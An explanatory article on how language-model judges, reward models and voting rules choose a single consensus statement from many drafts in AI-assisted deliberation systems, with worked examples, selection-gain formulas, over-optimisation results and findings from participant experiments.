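# Language Models as Judges of Candidate Consensus Statements

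## How one statement is chosen from many drafts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read what the members of a group think about a question and write a short statement that the whole group might accept. Systems that use them to help groups find common ground usually produce several drafts, sometimes dozens, and put only one forward as the group's position. The choice matters because some drafts can be acceptable to many more members than others. A second language model, a mathematical formula, or the participants themselves can choose the draft, and in practice systems often combine these methods.

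In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) sorted people in the United Kingdom into groups of four or five and showed each group a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Each participant typed a short opinion, and a language model wrote 16 drafts based on the question and the group's opinions. A second model estimated how much each participant would agree with each draft, and a formula combined these estimates into one score per draft. The group's members then saw the highest-scoring draft and rated it from 1 to 7.

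Each of the 16 drafts is a *candidate statement*, a text meant to express what the group could agree on. The *generator* is the model or person that writes the candidates, and the *selector* is whatever chooses the winner. *Endorsement* is the rating, ranking or vote that a participant gives a statement, not a model's prediction of it.

Some systems choose more than once. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor called the Habermas Machine. Participants ranked a few drafts, saw the winner, wrote critiques and then voted again on revised drafts. Models also helped choose, because each draft put to participants had already beaten others in a contest run entirely by models.

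### What can do the choosing

The easiest selector to set up is a *model judge*, a general language model with a written instruction to score, compare or rank texts. It can take all the opinions and drafts at once and name a winner, or compare two drafts at a time and pick the better one. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge for their public website, where AI agents deliberate on behalf of users. After an earlier ranking had cut the pool to three statements, the judge had to pick the one that the broadest group "would actively endorse, not just tolerate". The main attraction of a model judge is that it can be built without collecting ratings from participants. Without those ratings, however, nothing ties its assessment of broad appeal to what similar people have endorsed in the past.

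Model judges can make errors that have little to do with what a statement proposes. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt. To guard against this, Low and colleagues ran the pairwise comparisons in their evaluation in both orders and counted only the verdicts that agreed. *Verbosity bias* is a tendency to favour longer texts more than people's ratings warrant. Length affected participants' ratings and rankings in the experiments of Tessler and colleagues, so a judge that favours longer drafts exactly as much as people do is predicting them correctly. *Self-preference* is a tendency to favour text from the judge's own model more than quality or human ratings warrant.

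A *personalised reward model* takes a question, one person's written opinion and one statement, and produces a number representing how likely that person is to agree with the statement. The score doesn't depend on the other participants' opinions or the other drafts. Bakker and colleagues trained their model on participants' ratings. Each person rated six drafts, which gives up to fifteen pairs. The team dropped ties and excluded people whose ratings changed too much when they rated the same drafts again. From the remaining pairs, the model learned to predict which of two statements a person with a given opinion would rate higher. Choosing among 16 drafts for five people requires 80 scores and a rule for combining them. If the scores are converted into predicted rankings and the rule counts those rankings like ballots, the result is a *simulated election*.

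A model can also vote on a participant's behalf. On Habermolt, each user's agent interviews the user, keeps notes on their views, writes an opinion from those notes and then ranks every candidate statement. The platform prompts the agent to rank statements by how well they agree with the user's values, but also to rank vague statements low. A user who would have been happy with a cautious, general statement therefore gets a ballot biased against such statements. New drafts can arrive at any time, and the platform places each one in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next update their ballots, so each ballot temporarily includes a rank that neither the user nor the agent chose.

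Participants can choose the statement themselves, but reading every draft takes time. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged about 126 words, so 16 of them come to about 2,000 words for a single question. This is one reason designers use a model to narrow the pool first.

Even when everybody votes, people usually disagree, so choosing one statement requires an *aggregation rule*, a formula that takes individual scores or rankings and returns a single winner. The same formula can be applied to predicted votes, as in a simulated election, or to real votes only, as on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements.

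### One group, three possible winners

Rules that all sound fair can pick different statements from the same ratings. Suppose that five participants rate three drafts on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Participant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Statement A looks like the position of three people, and the other two reject it. Nobody objects much to B, and C is a compromise that leaves one person unhappy.

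The *highest mean* rule picks C. Bakker and colleagues call this the utilitarian rule, because it counts a point of agreement the same whoever it comes from. The *highest minimum* rule looks only at the least satisfied person and picks B, whose lowest rating is 4. They call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by the condition of the worst-off. Both rules belong to one family of formulas. If *u*ᵢ is the agreement of person *i* and there are *n* people, the group's score for a statement is

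W = [ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)),

where α sets how much weight falls on the dissatisfied. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean. As α grows without limit it approaches the minimum, and at α = 1, where the expression as written breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place. In the example C still leads at α = 4, and B has overtaken it by α = 5, so it takes a strong aversion to inequality before the bland statement wins.

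All of these formulas assume that one person's numbers can be compared with another's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call this assumption questionable in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and point out that it may reward exaggeration. In the example, participant 1 likes A best and can make it win by rating C at 1 instead of an honest 6, which lowers C's mean to 4.4, below A's 4.6.

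*Pairwise majority* avoids the problem by ignoring the size of the gaps. For every pair of statements, it counts how many people prefer each one. Participants 1 to 3 prefer A to both B and C, so A wins both contests by three votes to two, while C beats B by four to one. A statement that beats every other in this way is called a Condorcet winner. The group's choice is therefore A, even though two of the five participants gave it the lowest possible rating.

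Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose four people rank X first, then Y, then Z; three rank Y, Z, X; and two rank Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The *Schulze method* resolves such cases by also counting indirect victories. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) defines a path as a chain of comparisons from one option to another, which is as strong as its weakest link. One option ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. The direct link from X to Y has a strength of 6, while the path back through Z has a strength of 5, because only 5 people rank Z above X. X also has a path to Z through Y with a strength of 6, while the direct link from Z to X has a strength of 5, so X wins. The method always selects a Condorcet winner if one exists,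 so it picks A in the five-person example.

The Habermas Machine and Habermolt both use the Schulze method, which suits the task because it has a property called independence of clones, meaning that near-identical drafts do not take votes from each other. A generator that writes many drafts from the same opinions will produce near-copies, and the Habermas Machine's generator checked only for exact duplicates. Under a simple count of first choices, near-copies can split the vote. If four people out of seven favour one draft and three favour another, adding a near-copy of the first can split its supporters two and two, so the minority's draft wins with three votes.

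A *Bradley–Terry* score starts from the same pairwise choices but fits a statistical model to them. Every statement *i* receives a strength *s*ᵢ, and the model puts the probability that *i* beats *j* at

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)).

Fitting means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, and the statement with the greatest strength is chosen. The data can come from rankings, as in the tests by Low and colleagues, where a ranking of 15 statements yields 105 pairwise outcomes. The method can also use a judge's verdicts on only some of the pairs, as long as the comparisons link all the statements. When every pair has been compared equally often, the order of the strengths follows the number of wins. In the five-person example, A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, and B wins three. A and C therefore tie, even though A beats C head to head, because C beats B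 by a wider margin than A does.

### When the scores come from a model that is wrong

The numbers so far came from the participants themselves. Suppose a model predicts them instead, and its only error is to overrate B by 1.5 points for every participant. This is a *shared error*, because it goes in the same direction for everyone. Averaging cancels much of the error when a model guesses too high for some people and too low for others, but it does not reduce a shared error, however many participants there are.

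| Rule | Winner on true ratings | Winner when the model overrates B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | C | B |
| Highest minimum | B | B |
| Pairwise majority, Schulze | A | A |
| Bradley–Terry | A and C tie | A |

B's predicted mean rises from 4.4 to 5.9, above C's 5.4, so the mean rule selects B, which has the lowest true mean of the three. The majority winner does not change, because participants 1 to 3 rate A three points above B and an error of 1.5 points is too small to reverse that order. Under Bradley–Terry, the error about B removes one of C's wins over B, which breaks the tie between A and C in favour of A.

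Shared error can also change the outcome under majority rules. They hold up in this example because of where the error fell. If the model had overrated C by one point, participants 1 to 3 would have appeared indifferent between A and C, the other two would still have preferred C, and C would have become the majority winner. Small errors don't change rankings when the drafts' scores are far apart, but drafts written by one generator from one set of opinions may well have similar scores.

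The highest minimum rule is sensitive to another kind of error. A reward model trained on pairs learns how one person's scores for two statements differ, but the training doesn't set a common zero point for different people. Adding three points to every predicted score for participant 5 changes no pairwise prediction. The mean rule still picks C, but the highest minimum rule switches from B to C because C's lowest score rises to 6 while B's stays at 4.

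How accurate a model has to be therefore depends on the rule that uses its output. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, build this into their definition of a digital representative, a model that takes a person's part in a group decision. The representative should lead to outcomes with the same expected value as the person's own participation would, even if it doesn't reproduce their behaviour exactly. They measure the largest discrepancy across a class of decision procedures. Their case study has models write opinions and critiques, but the idea also applies to ballots. Suppose a model voting on behalf of participant 5 wrongly ranks C above B. Under pairwise majority, the error doesn't change the winner, since A still wins both of its contests by three to two, but under Bradley–Terry, C now has seven wins to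 A's six and takes first place outright.

The *ranking gain* is the extra endorsement a group gets from choosing among the candidates instead of taking one at random. In the example, a random draft has an average true mean rating of 4.8. Choosing C raises this to 5.4, a gain of 0.6 points, while the mean rule with the faulty predictions chooses a draft rated 4.4, which is worse than a random choice. The majority's choice, A, is also slightly worse than a random draft, at 4.6, although three of the five participants like it best. The measured gain therefore depends on how the group's preference is defined.

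In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues think it unlikely that any model will ever predict participants' preferences perfectly, and they add that subtle, systematic errors are hard to rule out. The remaining empirical questions are how often a model picks a statement that the group would not have picked, and what the group loses if no model is used to pick one.

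## Theory: what an imperfect predictor of approval can select

A model that predicts approval badly can still choose better than chance if it has enough drafts. People judge more accurately but can read only a few drafts. A short formula shows how accuracy trades off against the number of drafts.

### The ranking gain

Suppose a generator writes *N* drafts on one question. Each draft has a true approval, which is the average rating the group's members would give it on careful reading, and a predicted approval, which is the score the selector uses. Let *s* be the standard deviation of true approval among the drafts. Let *r* be the correlation between predicted and true approval, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one.

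If the two quantities are jointly normal (a bell curve in two dimensions), a draft whose prediction lies *z* standard deviations above average has a true approval that lies, on average, *r* · *s* · *z* above average. The selector takes the draft with the highest prediction. With *N* independent drafts, that prediction lies on average *m*(*N*) standard deviations above the mean, where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected ranking gain is therefore

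G = r · s · m(N).

The values of *r* below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Selector | Drafts | r (illustrative) | m(N) | Ranking gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.93s |
| Model | 16 | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.88s |
| Model | 16 | 0.7 | 1.77 | 1.24s |
| Model | 32 | 0.5 | 2.07 | 1.03s |
| Model | 32 | 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.45s |

Participants get an *r* below 1 because people don't always rate the same text identically. With these numbers, a model choosing among 16 drafts gains more than participants choosing among 4 if its *r* is above 0.52. If a designer defines approval as the votes themselves, the participants' *r* is 1, which raises their gain to 1.03s and the model's break-even *r* to 0.58.

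Each extra draft adds less than the one before. Doubling the pool from 16 to 32 raises the gain by 17%, about as much as improving *r* from 0.5 to 0.59. The gain is also proportional to *s*, the standard deviation of the drafts' mean ratings. If *s* is half a point on a seven-point scale, a gain of 1.24*s* is 0.62 points. If the generator writes near-copies and *s* is a tenth of a point, the same selector gains 0.12 points and a perfect one gains 0.18.

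Both *r* and *s* have to be measured across drafts written for the same question. A model that correctly predicts lower ratings for statements about abortion than for statements about recycling could show a high correlation across a whole dataset, but its ranking gain would be zero if it couldn't predict which of 16 statements about abortion a group would prefer.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also treat improving a language model's answers as a choice among independent normal draws. They prove that the gain can't exceed *s*√(2*K*), where *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection shifts the output from the generator's unselected output. The conventional value of *K* for taking the best of *N* is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. For 16 drafts that is 1.84, so the ceiling is 1.92*s*. A perfect selector gains 1.77*s*,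 so any other method that shifts the output by the same small amount could do only slightly better.

Systems can also combine the two kinds of selector, as the Habermas Machine did. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its model-run contests had 16 drafts and that participants ranked four winners. Suppose the model's *r* is 0.5. The four winners are then 0.88s above average, and they still differ from one another almost as much as unselected drafts do, because a weak predictor leaves most of the variation in place. If people judge them with the same precision as in the table, their vote adds about 0.82s, for a total of 1.7s. At *r* = 0.7 the total is about 1.95s. A model that chose alone from all 64 drafts would get 1.17s at *r* = 0.5 and 1.64s at *r* = 0.7. In this calculation, adding the human vote improves the result in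 both cases, and by more when the model is worse.

### Errors that participants share

The same formula shows how much a shared error costs. Suppose a selector averages predicted ratings, and its prediction for participant *i* and draft *j* equals the true rating plus a shared error *c*ⱼ and an independent error *e*ᵢⱼ. Averaging over *n* participants divides only the variance of the independent error by *n*. If neither error depends on true approval, the correlation becomes

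r = s / √(s² + σ_c² + σ_e²/n),

where σ_c and σ_e are the standard deviations of the shared and independent errors. The table takes the independent error to be twice as large as *s* and compares a model that has no shared error with one whose shared error is as large as *s*. The gains are for 16 drafts.

| Participants | r, no shared error | Gain | r, with shared error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
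| 1 | 0.45 | 0.79s | 0.41 | 0.72s |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.32s | 0.60 | 1.06s |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.73s | 0.70 | 1.24s |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.77s | 0.71 | 1.25s |

The shared error hardly matters when a model predicts one person's approval, but it is almost the only error that matters for a group of a hundred. A model that looks mediocre at predicting individuals may therefore be excellent for a large group or fall well short of that, and we can't tell which from the accuracy of its individual predictions.

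In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to predict how far people would agree with statements. They found that language models tended to rate short, generic statements too favourably, which is plausibly a shared error. To correct this, they also asked for a score of how many of the person's specific points the statement contained, and subtracted a penalty when that score was low. The user sets the size of the penalty. This method corrects a bias that somebody has already noticed, and too large a penalty would create a shared error in the opposite direction.

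### Why a larger pool can make the choice worse

The draft with the highest prediction is likely to be both good and overrated. In the table's model with shared error, once there are enough participants that only the shared error remains, half of the winner's apparent lead is real and half is error. Each half is worth 0.73s with 4 drafts and 1.46s with 32. As drafts are added, the winner's predicted score overstates its approval by a growing amount, but its true approval also rises. Under the normal model with a positive *r*, adding drafts never lowers the winner's true approval on average.

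That reassurance depends on the tails of the distribution. Errors may be small for nearly every draft and enormous for a few, for example when a particular turn of phrase sends the score far up. Suppose 2% of drafts contain such a phrase, that the selector always picks one of them if it can, and that these drafts' true approval averages one *s* below that of the others. For the sound drafts the selector has an *r* of 0.7. The gain, measured from the average sound draft, then behaves as follows:

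| Drafts | Chance that the pool contains a flawed draft | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.59s |
| 8 | 15% | 0.70s |
| 16 | 28% | 0.62s |
| 32 | 48% | 0.28s |
| 64 | 73% | −0.28s |

The flaw would be easy to miss in an accuracy test, since it affects one draft in fifty. A designer who saw a substantial gain with 8 drafts and then switched to 64 would do worse than by choosing a draft at random.

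This pattern is usually called over-optimisation, and the classic experiments on it are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its labels. Since the gold model could score any text, they could track the supposedly true score as they optimised harder against the proxy. It rose at first and then stalled or fell, both when they picked the best of *n* texts and when they trained a model against the proxy with reinforcement learning.

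Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment to find out how the attainable gain depends on the amount of training data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any pool size. That peak grew roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve proportional to ln *M* fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form can't be determined from that proxy's results. On either curve, ten times as much training data gives only a modest improvement.

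Deliberation systems that choose among 4 or 16 drafts are at the low end of this range, where the gold score was generally still rising. It is uncertain how far this result applies to human groups, because a model stood in for people in these experiments. Aouad and colleagues name a test with human preferences as future work. Their theorem for noisy labels also assumes that each label errs independently, so enough comparisons reveal the true order. But if the raters who supplied the labels all like longer statements more than the eventual participants do, the proxy will learn that preference more precisely as the data grow.

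The remedies they list include robust ensembles of reward models and pessimistic scoring, which lowers a text's score where the prediction is uncertain. Shared error is a problem for ensembles too. Averaging five models trained on the same raters can cancel out their random errors, but it keeps any error that all five make.

### Training the generator on the judge's scores

A selector that chooses among finished drafts can only return something the generator has already written. With 16 drafts, *K* can't exceed 1.84, whatever scores the judge gives. If developers instead use those scores to train the generator, this limit no longer applies, and *K* can keep growing as long as training continues, unless they add a penalty to limit it.

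Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged further from the initial model than best-of-*n* selection did for the same rise or fall in gold score. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was nevertheless similar for the two methods. In later experiments by Aouad and colleagues, an idealised version of reinforcement learning followed the same growth curve as best-of-*n*. The choice between selection and training therefore seems to matter less than how strongly the designer optimises, and training allows much stronger optimisation.

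Some training methods learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation there as well. The curve they fitted has the form

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with d = √K,

where α and β are positive constants. It peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at zero when *d* is e times as large. Correcting the training objective for length did not cure the problem and may have made it worse. Their measure of quality was itself a model's verdict, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to a reference text, so the results don't show directly where human approval would have peaked.

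Training the generator with a biased judge also weakens any safeguard that comes afterwards, including a final human vote. If the judge rewards the flawed phrase that appeared in 2% of drafts, and training raises its frequency to 90%, all four drafts in a set will contain it about 66% of the time. Participants voting on such a set cannot avoid the phrase, even if they all dislike it.

### When the predictions are ballots

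In a simulated election, a voting rule combines the model's predictions, and independent errors in those predictions don't always cancel. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied this problem for a food bank that wanted to automate choosing which organisation should receive a donation. They collected about 100 pairwise comparisons from each stakeholder and trained a model of each person's preferences. The models predicted roughly 90% of comparisons correctly. They then asked which voting rules would give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones.

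The Borda count does well on this test. On each ballot, it gives a draft one point for every draft ranked below it, so when all participants rank all the drafts, it produces the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance of getting their order wrong shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that a large family of majority-based rules, including the Schulze method, lacks this property.

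Errors in predicting individual rankings can reverse a majority vote. Say that out of 100 participants, 60 rank draft X one place above draft Y, and 40 rank Y ten places above X. X wins the true vote by 60 to 40. If a model orders neighbouring drafts correctly two times in three and almost never reverses drafts that are ten places apart, it will reverse about 20 of the 60 ballots that favour X and hardly any of the others. Y then wins the predicted vote by about 60 to 40. Adding participants in the same proportions makes the reversal more certain. Under the Borda count, Y wins either way, by 340 points on the true ballots and about 380 on the predicted ones.

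This supports matching the voting rule to the source of the ballots. A designer might reasonably use the Schulze method when people rank the drafts and Borda when a model predicts the rankings, although the two rules reflect different definitions of what the group wants. The theorem also assumes that errors on different voters' ballots are independent. If the model overrates a draft on every ballot, that assumption fails, and the draft gains Borda points from all of them.

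### Guarantees when the predictions are perfect

Research on generative social choice studies what a procedure can guarantee to every possible group of participants, instead of how well it does on average. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) considers a process that turns the opinions of *n* people into a slate of *k* statements. The process relies on a language model to answer two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query asks for the statement whose *q*-th highest rating among a given set of people is as high as possible.

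Their standard is *balanced justified representation*. The process assigns each of the *n* participants to one of the *k* statements on the slate, and each statement gets an equal share of the participants, up to rounding. The slate fails the standard if, for some statement (on the slate or not) and some rating level θ, at least *n*/*k* people would all rate that statement θ or higher but their assigned statements below θ. So if a group is large enough to deserve its own statement and one statement would satisfy all its members, a slate that meets the standard must satisfy at least one of them.

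Their procedure fills the slate one statement at a time. Each round uses a query to find the statement whose (*n*/*k*)-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, assigns it to the *n*/*k* people who rate it highest, and removes them. To see why this works when *n*/*k* is a whole number, suppose some group could complain, and consider the first of its members to be assigned. The whole group was still available in that round, so the query could have returned the statement they all rate θ or higher. The statement it did return must therefore have been rated θ or higher by at least *n*/*k* people, including the member assigned to it. That member has no complaint, which contradicts the assumption.

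The guarantee is very weak for a single consensus statement. With *k* = 1, the only group large enough to complain is everybody, and they can complain only if some other statement would give every one of them a higher rating than the chosen statement gives to anyone. Drafts A, B and C in the five-person example all pass this test. The procedure is more selective than its guarantee, since with *k* = 1 it becomes the highest minimum rule and selects B. The theorem is useful for groups willing to publish several statements side by side, but it is little help in choosing one compromise as a group's only position.

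### What survives when the answers are approximate

Boehmer and colleagues extended the theory to models that make mistakes. They also limited the total number of words in the slate. Four parameters describe the errors. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β. The statement returned by a generative query may have only a fraction γ of the best statement's support, and its supporters may rate it up to δ below the required level. The query may also search only among statements that fit within a fraction μ of the length limit it was given.

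With these errors, a modified procedure still guarantees a weaker form of representation. A group has a valid complaint only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as the standard would otherwise require and its members rate their assigned statements more than 2β + δ below θ. If ratings run from 1 to 6, with β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the group must be 38% larger than its fair share and the permitted shortfall is three points. The guarantee would still hold if people who could all have had a statement they rate at 6 got one they rate at 3.

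Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no procedure can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ, so a better algorithm won't remove the need for better predictions. In simulations with 60 artificial participants and random errors, the results were much better than the worst-case bound, but the errors still often kept the modified procedure from meeting the exact standard. It met the standard in all 100 simulated cases when the answers were perfect, failed in 45 with the error levels above, and failed in all 100 when β and δ were 2 and γ and μ were 0.7.

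A process's queries must also cover enough participants, which is a constraint because a model can read only so much text at once. Fish and colleagues show that if each generative query can cover only slightly fewer than *n*/*k* participants, no process can guarantee representation for every possible pattern of preferences. If preferences have some structure, random samples of participants are enough. The required sample size then grows with *k*⁴ and the VC dimension, but not with *n*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group in which, for every subset, some statement is supported by exactly those members.

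### A guarantee for a single statement

Chooi and colleagues offer a standard that still constrains the choice when there is only one winner. A group that makes up a fraction *t* of all participants can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *t* of the alternatives to it. For example, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better. The statements that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*.

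In the five-person example, participants 4 and 5 make up 40% of the group and prefer two of the three drafts to A. Two thirds is above the 60% threshold for a group of their size, so they can block A, the majority's choice. Participants 1 to 3 can block B in the same way. This leaves only C, the compromise draft, which also had the highest mean.

When a generator can produce endless drafts, the standard uses shares of the generator's output in place of shares of the alternatives. It also allows a tolerance ε, which a blocking group must clear on top of the usual threshold. A handful of drafts will probably include an acceptable one. For 95% confidence, 30 drafts are enough with ε = 0.1, and 16 with ε = 0.19. Identifying the acceptable draft takes far more information. Chooi and colleagues propose a procedure that samples many drafts, asks one randomly chosen participant after another to strike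 out the worst one left, and keeps the last survivor. Their proof requires about 10,800 drafts, and almost as many answers from participants, for the same ε and confidence. The constants are loose, but they also prove that in the worst case the number needed by any method grows with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for producing an acceptable draft.

They also use this standard to criticise the Schulze method's independence of clones. If a generator writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slim majority likes the insult, the Schulze method selects the insulting statement. Under the veto core, the minority can block it because nearly all of the generator's output is better for them. This protection depends on the generator. If most of its drafts were insulting, the same minority would have too few better alternatives to block one. The theorem also covers only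 sampling and assumes that people answer for themselves, so the proof doesn't account for the errors of a model that predicts which draft they would strike out.

### Checking the conditions in practice

Most of the quantities in these theorems cannot be observed directly. The error β is a maximum over every participant and every statement that anyone could write, so tests on real ratings can only give a lower bound on it. Fish and colleagues measured an average error of 0.93 on a seven-point scale, but the largest error remains unknown. Measuring γ would require knowing the best possible statement. People can run the procedure of Boehmer and colleagues without knowing any of these numbers, but then they do not know how strong a guarantee they have.

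Boehmer and colleagues ran a more modest test. They took 51 Polis users who had voted both for and against other people's comments and checked whether the model gave higher average scores to the comments each user had supported. It did for 84% of them. The result was also 84% when they gave the same model a second, quite different prompt. The gaps in average score between supported and opposed comments were only weakly correlated across the two prompts (0.13), which they take as a sign that the prompts are fairly independent. However, both prompts failed for 4 of the 51 users, when independent failures would have produced about 1. This hints at shared error, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

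To look for violations of the exact standard, the same team drew 100 of the statements their system had generated along the way for each of four datasets. They then tested whether any group could cite one of those statements as grounds for objecting to the final slate. Between 5% and 19% of the statements revealed a violation, compared with 13% to 68% for simpler methods. The ratings in this test came from the second prompt, so the result holds only as far as that prompt predicts people's ratings correctly.

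The ranking gain is easier to measure. Researchers can estimate *r* by asking participants to rate all the drafts on a question, including those the model ranked low. With 16 drafts and a true *r* of 0.7, a single question gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.13, and fifty questions reduce that to about 0.02. Researchers can also measure the gain without the formula and its assumption of normality by showing a group both the selected draft and one drawn at random and comparing the ratings.

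## Experiments with participants: how much the ranking step adds

Bakker and colleagues made that comparison in their 2022 experiment. Participants rated the statements chosen by the full system and drafts from the same generator that had not gone through the ranking step. The difference between the two sets of ratings is the ranking gain. Tessler and colleagues later tested the ranking step again in the Habermas Machine, with a new reward model and a different voting rule, and they credit it with more of their system's success.

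### A chosen draft against a random one

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people and put them in 746 groups. Just under half of the people supplied ratings for training, and the other 1,687 took part in evaluations. For each question, participants had five minutes to write an opinion. They also rated a one-sentence position statement, for example that the government should increase taxes on the rich. The team used these ratings to determine whether the question divided the group, and about half of the questions did.

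The main comparison used four ways of producing a statement, all built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters:

- *Prompted, no examples.* The model received the question and the opinions and wrote one statement.
- *Prompted, three examples.* The prompt also contained three earlier questions, each with its opinions and a consensus statement. This is known as few-shot prompting.
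- *Fine-tuned.* The team trained the model further on statements that earlier participants had rated as well written, and showed participants a single draft as it came.
- *Fine-tuned and ranked.* The same fine-tuned model wrote 16 drafts, and the system put forward the one with the highest mean predicted agreement.

Each method supplied two statements per question. Participants rated every statement twice, in two random orders, for agreement and writing quality. The team dropped the 31% of evaluation participants whose two sets of ratings didn't match well enough.

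One group in the appendix by Bakker and colleagues was asked whether smoking should be banned in the home. One of the four members wanted it banned everywhere. The other three thought a ban at home was impractical or not the government's business, although two of them worried about children. The ranked system's statement supported a ban in public places and opposed one in the home. The members rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7 on the seven-point scale, a mean of 5.5. The unranked draft from the fine-tuned model proposed a ban in homes with children, and they rated it 4, 6, 2 and 4, a mean of 4. The statements from the two prompted models each averaged 3.5. The person who wanted a total ban rated the ban in homes with children lower than the statement that opposed any ban at home, which suggests that it is hard to predict what people will accept from their positions alone.

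The typical difference was much smaller than in this example. The team estimated it with an ordinal regression, which treats the seven ratings as ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. The regression also accounts for some participants being more generous and some questions being easier. The coefficients show how much each addition to the system raised agreement, with standard errors in brackets. "Familiar topics" are new questions on subjects that came up in training, and "new topics" are questions on subjects the team held back from training.

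| Addition | Familiar topics (530 people, groups of five) | New topics (267 people, groups of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.17 (0.09) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.35 (0.07) |
| Choosing among 16 drafts | 0.12 (0.05) | 0.26 (0.07) |

A coefficient of 0.12 multiplies the odds that a rating reaches a given step of the scale by *e*^0.12, or 1.13. If a typical participant has a 50% chance of at least "agreeing" with a random draft, choosing among 16 drafts raises that chance to 53%. A coefficient of 0.40 would raise it to 60%. On familiar topics, then, choosing accounted for a bit less than a quarter of the full system's improvement over prompting with examples, and fine-tuning for the rest.

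The gain from choosing on familiar topics is statistically significant (*p* = 0.011), but its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.21, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The larger gain on new topics, measured with different participants (*p* = 0.0002), makes a negligible effect much less likely. The two estimates differ by only 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that choosing helps more on new topics. Averaging the results from familiar and new topics, weighted by their precision, gives a gain of about 0.16 from choosing and 0.38 from fine-tuning.

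A small ranking gain can mean that the reward model predicts poorly or that the 16 drafts were very similar. The experiment doesn't show which, because participants never rated the 15 drafts that lost. The team tried to vary the drafts by shuffling the order of the opinions before generating each one. The reward model may also have been trained more on easy choices than on hard ones. According to the appendix, the team trained it only on pairs of statements that a participant had rated at least two points apart, which left 10,434 pairs. They report that this filter improved its predictions even on pairs rated one point apart. But when selecting a draft, it presumably often had to choose between drafts that people would rate almost the same.

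### More gain on unanimity than on average ratings

The ranking step looks more important when measured by how often a group fully agreed. For the questions that had divided a group, Bakker and colleagues counted how many statements divided the group less than the position statement had, and how many questions had a statement with unanimous agreement. A statement counted as unanimous if every participant at least somewhat agreed with it (the formula leaves out neutral ratings). Brackets show 95% intervals.

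| Measure | Prompted, three examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements less divisive than the position statement | 53.1% (49.4–57.2) | 58.8% (54.9–62.6) | 65.6% (61.9–69.3) |
| Questions with a unanimous statement | 31.6% (26.4–36.6) | 31.9% (26.8–36.9) | 40.8% (35.4–46.2) |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the rate of unanimity, which was 33.8% even for the prompt without examples. Choosing among 16 drafts added 8.9 percentage points. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance because it is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the two figures as independent, although the intervals for the last two columns overlap slightly. On the less demanding measure, fine-tuning added 5.7 points and choosing among drafts added 6.8.

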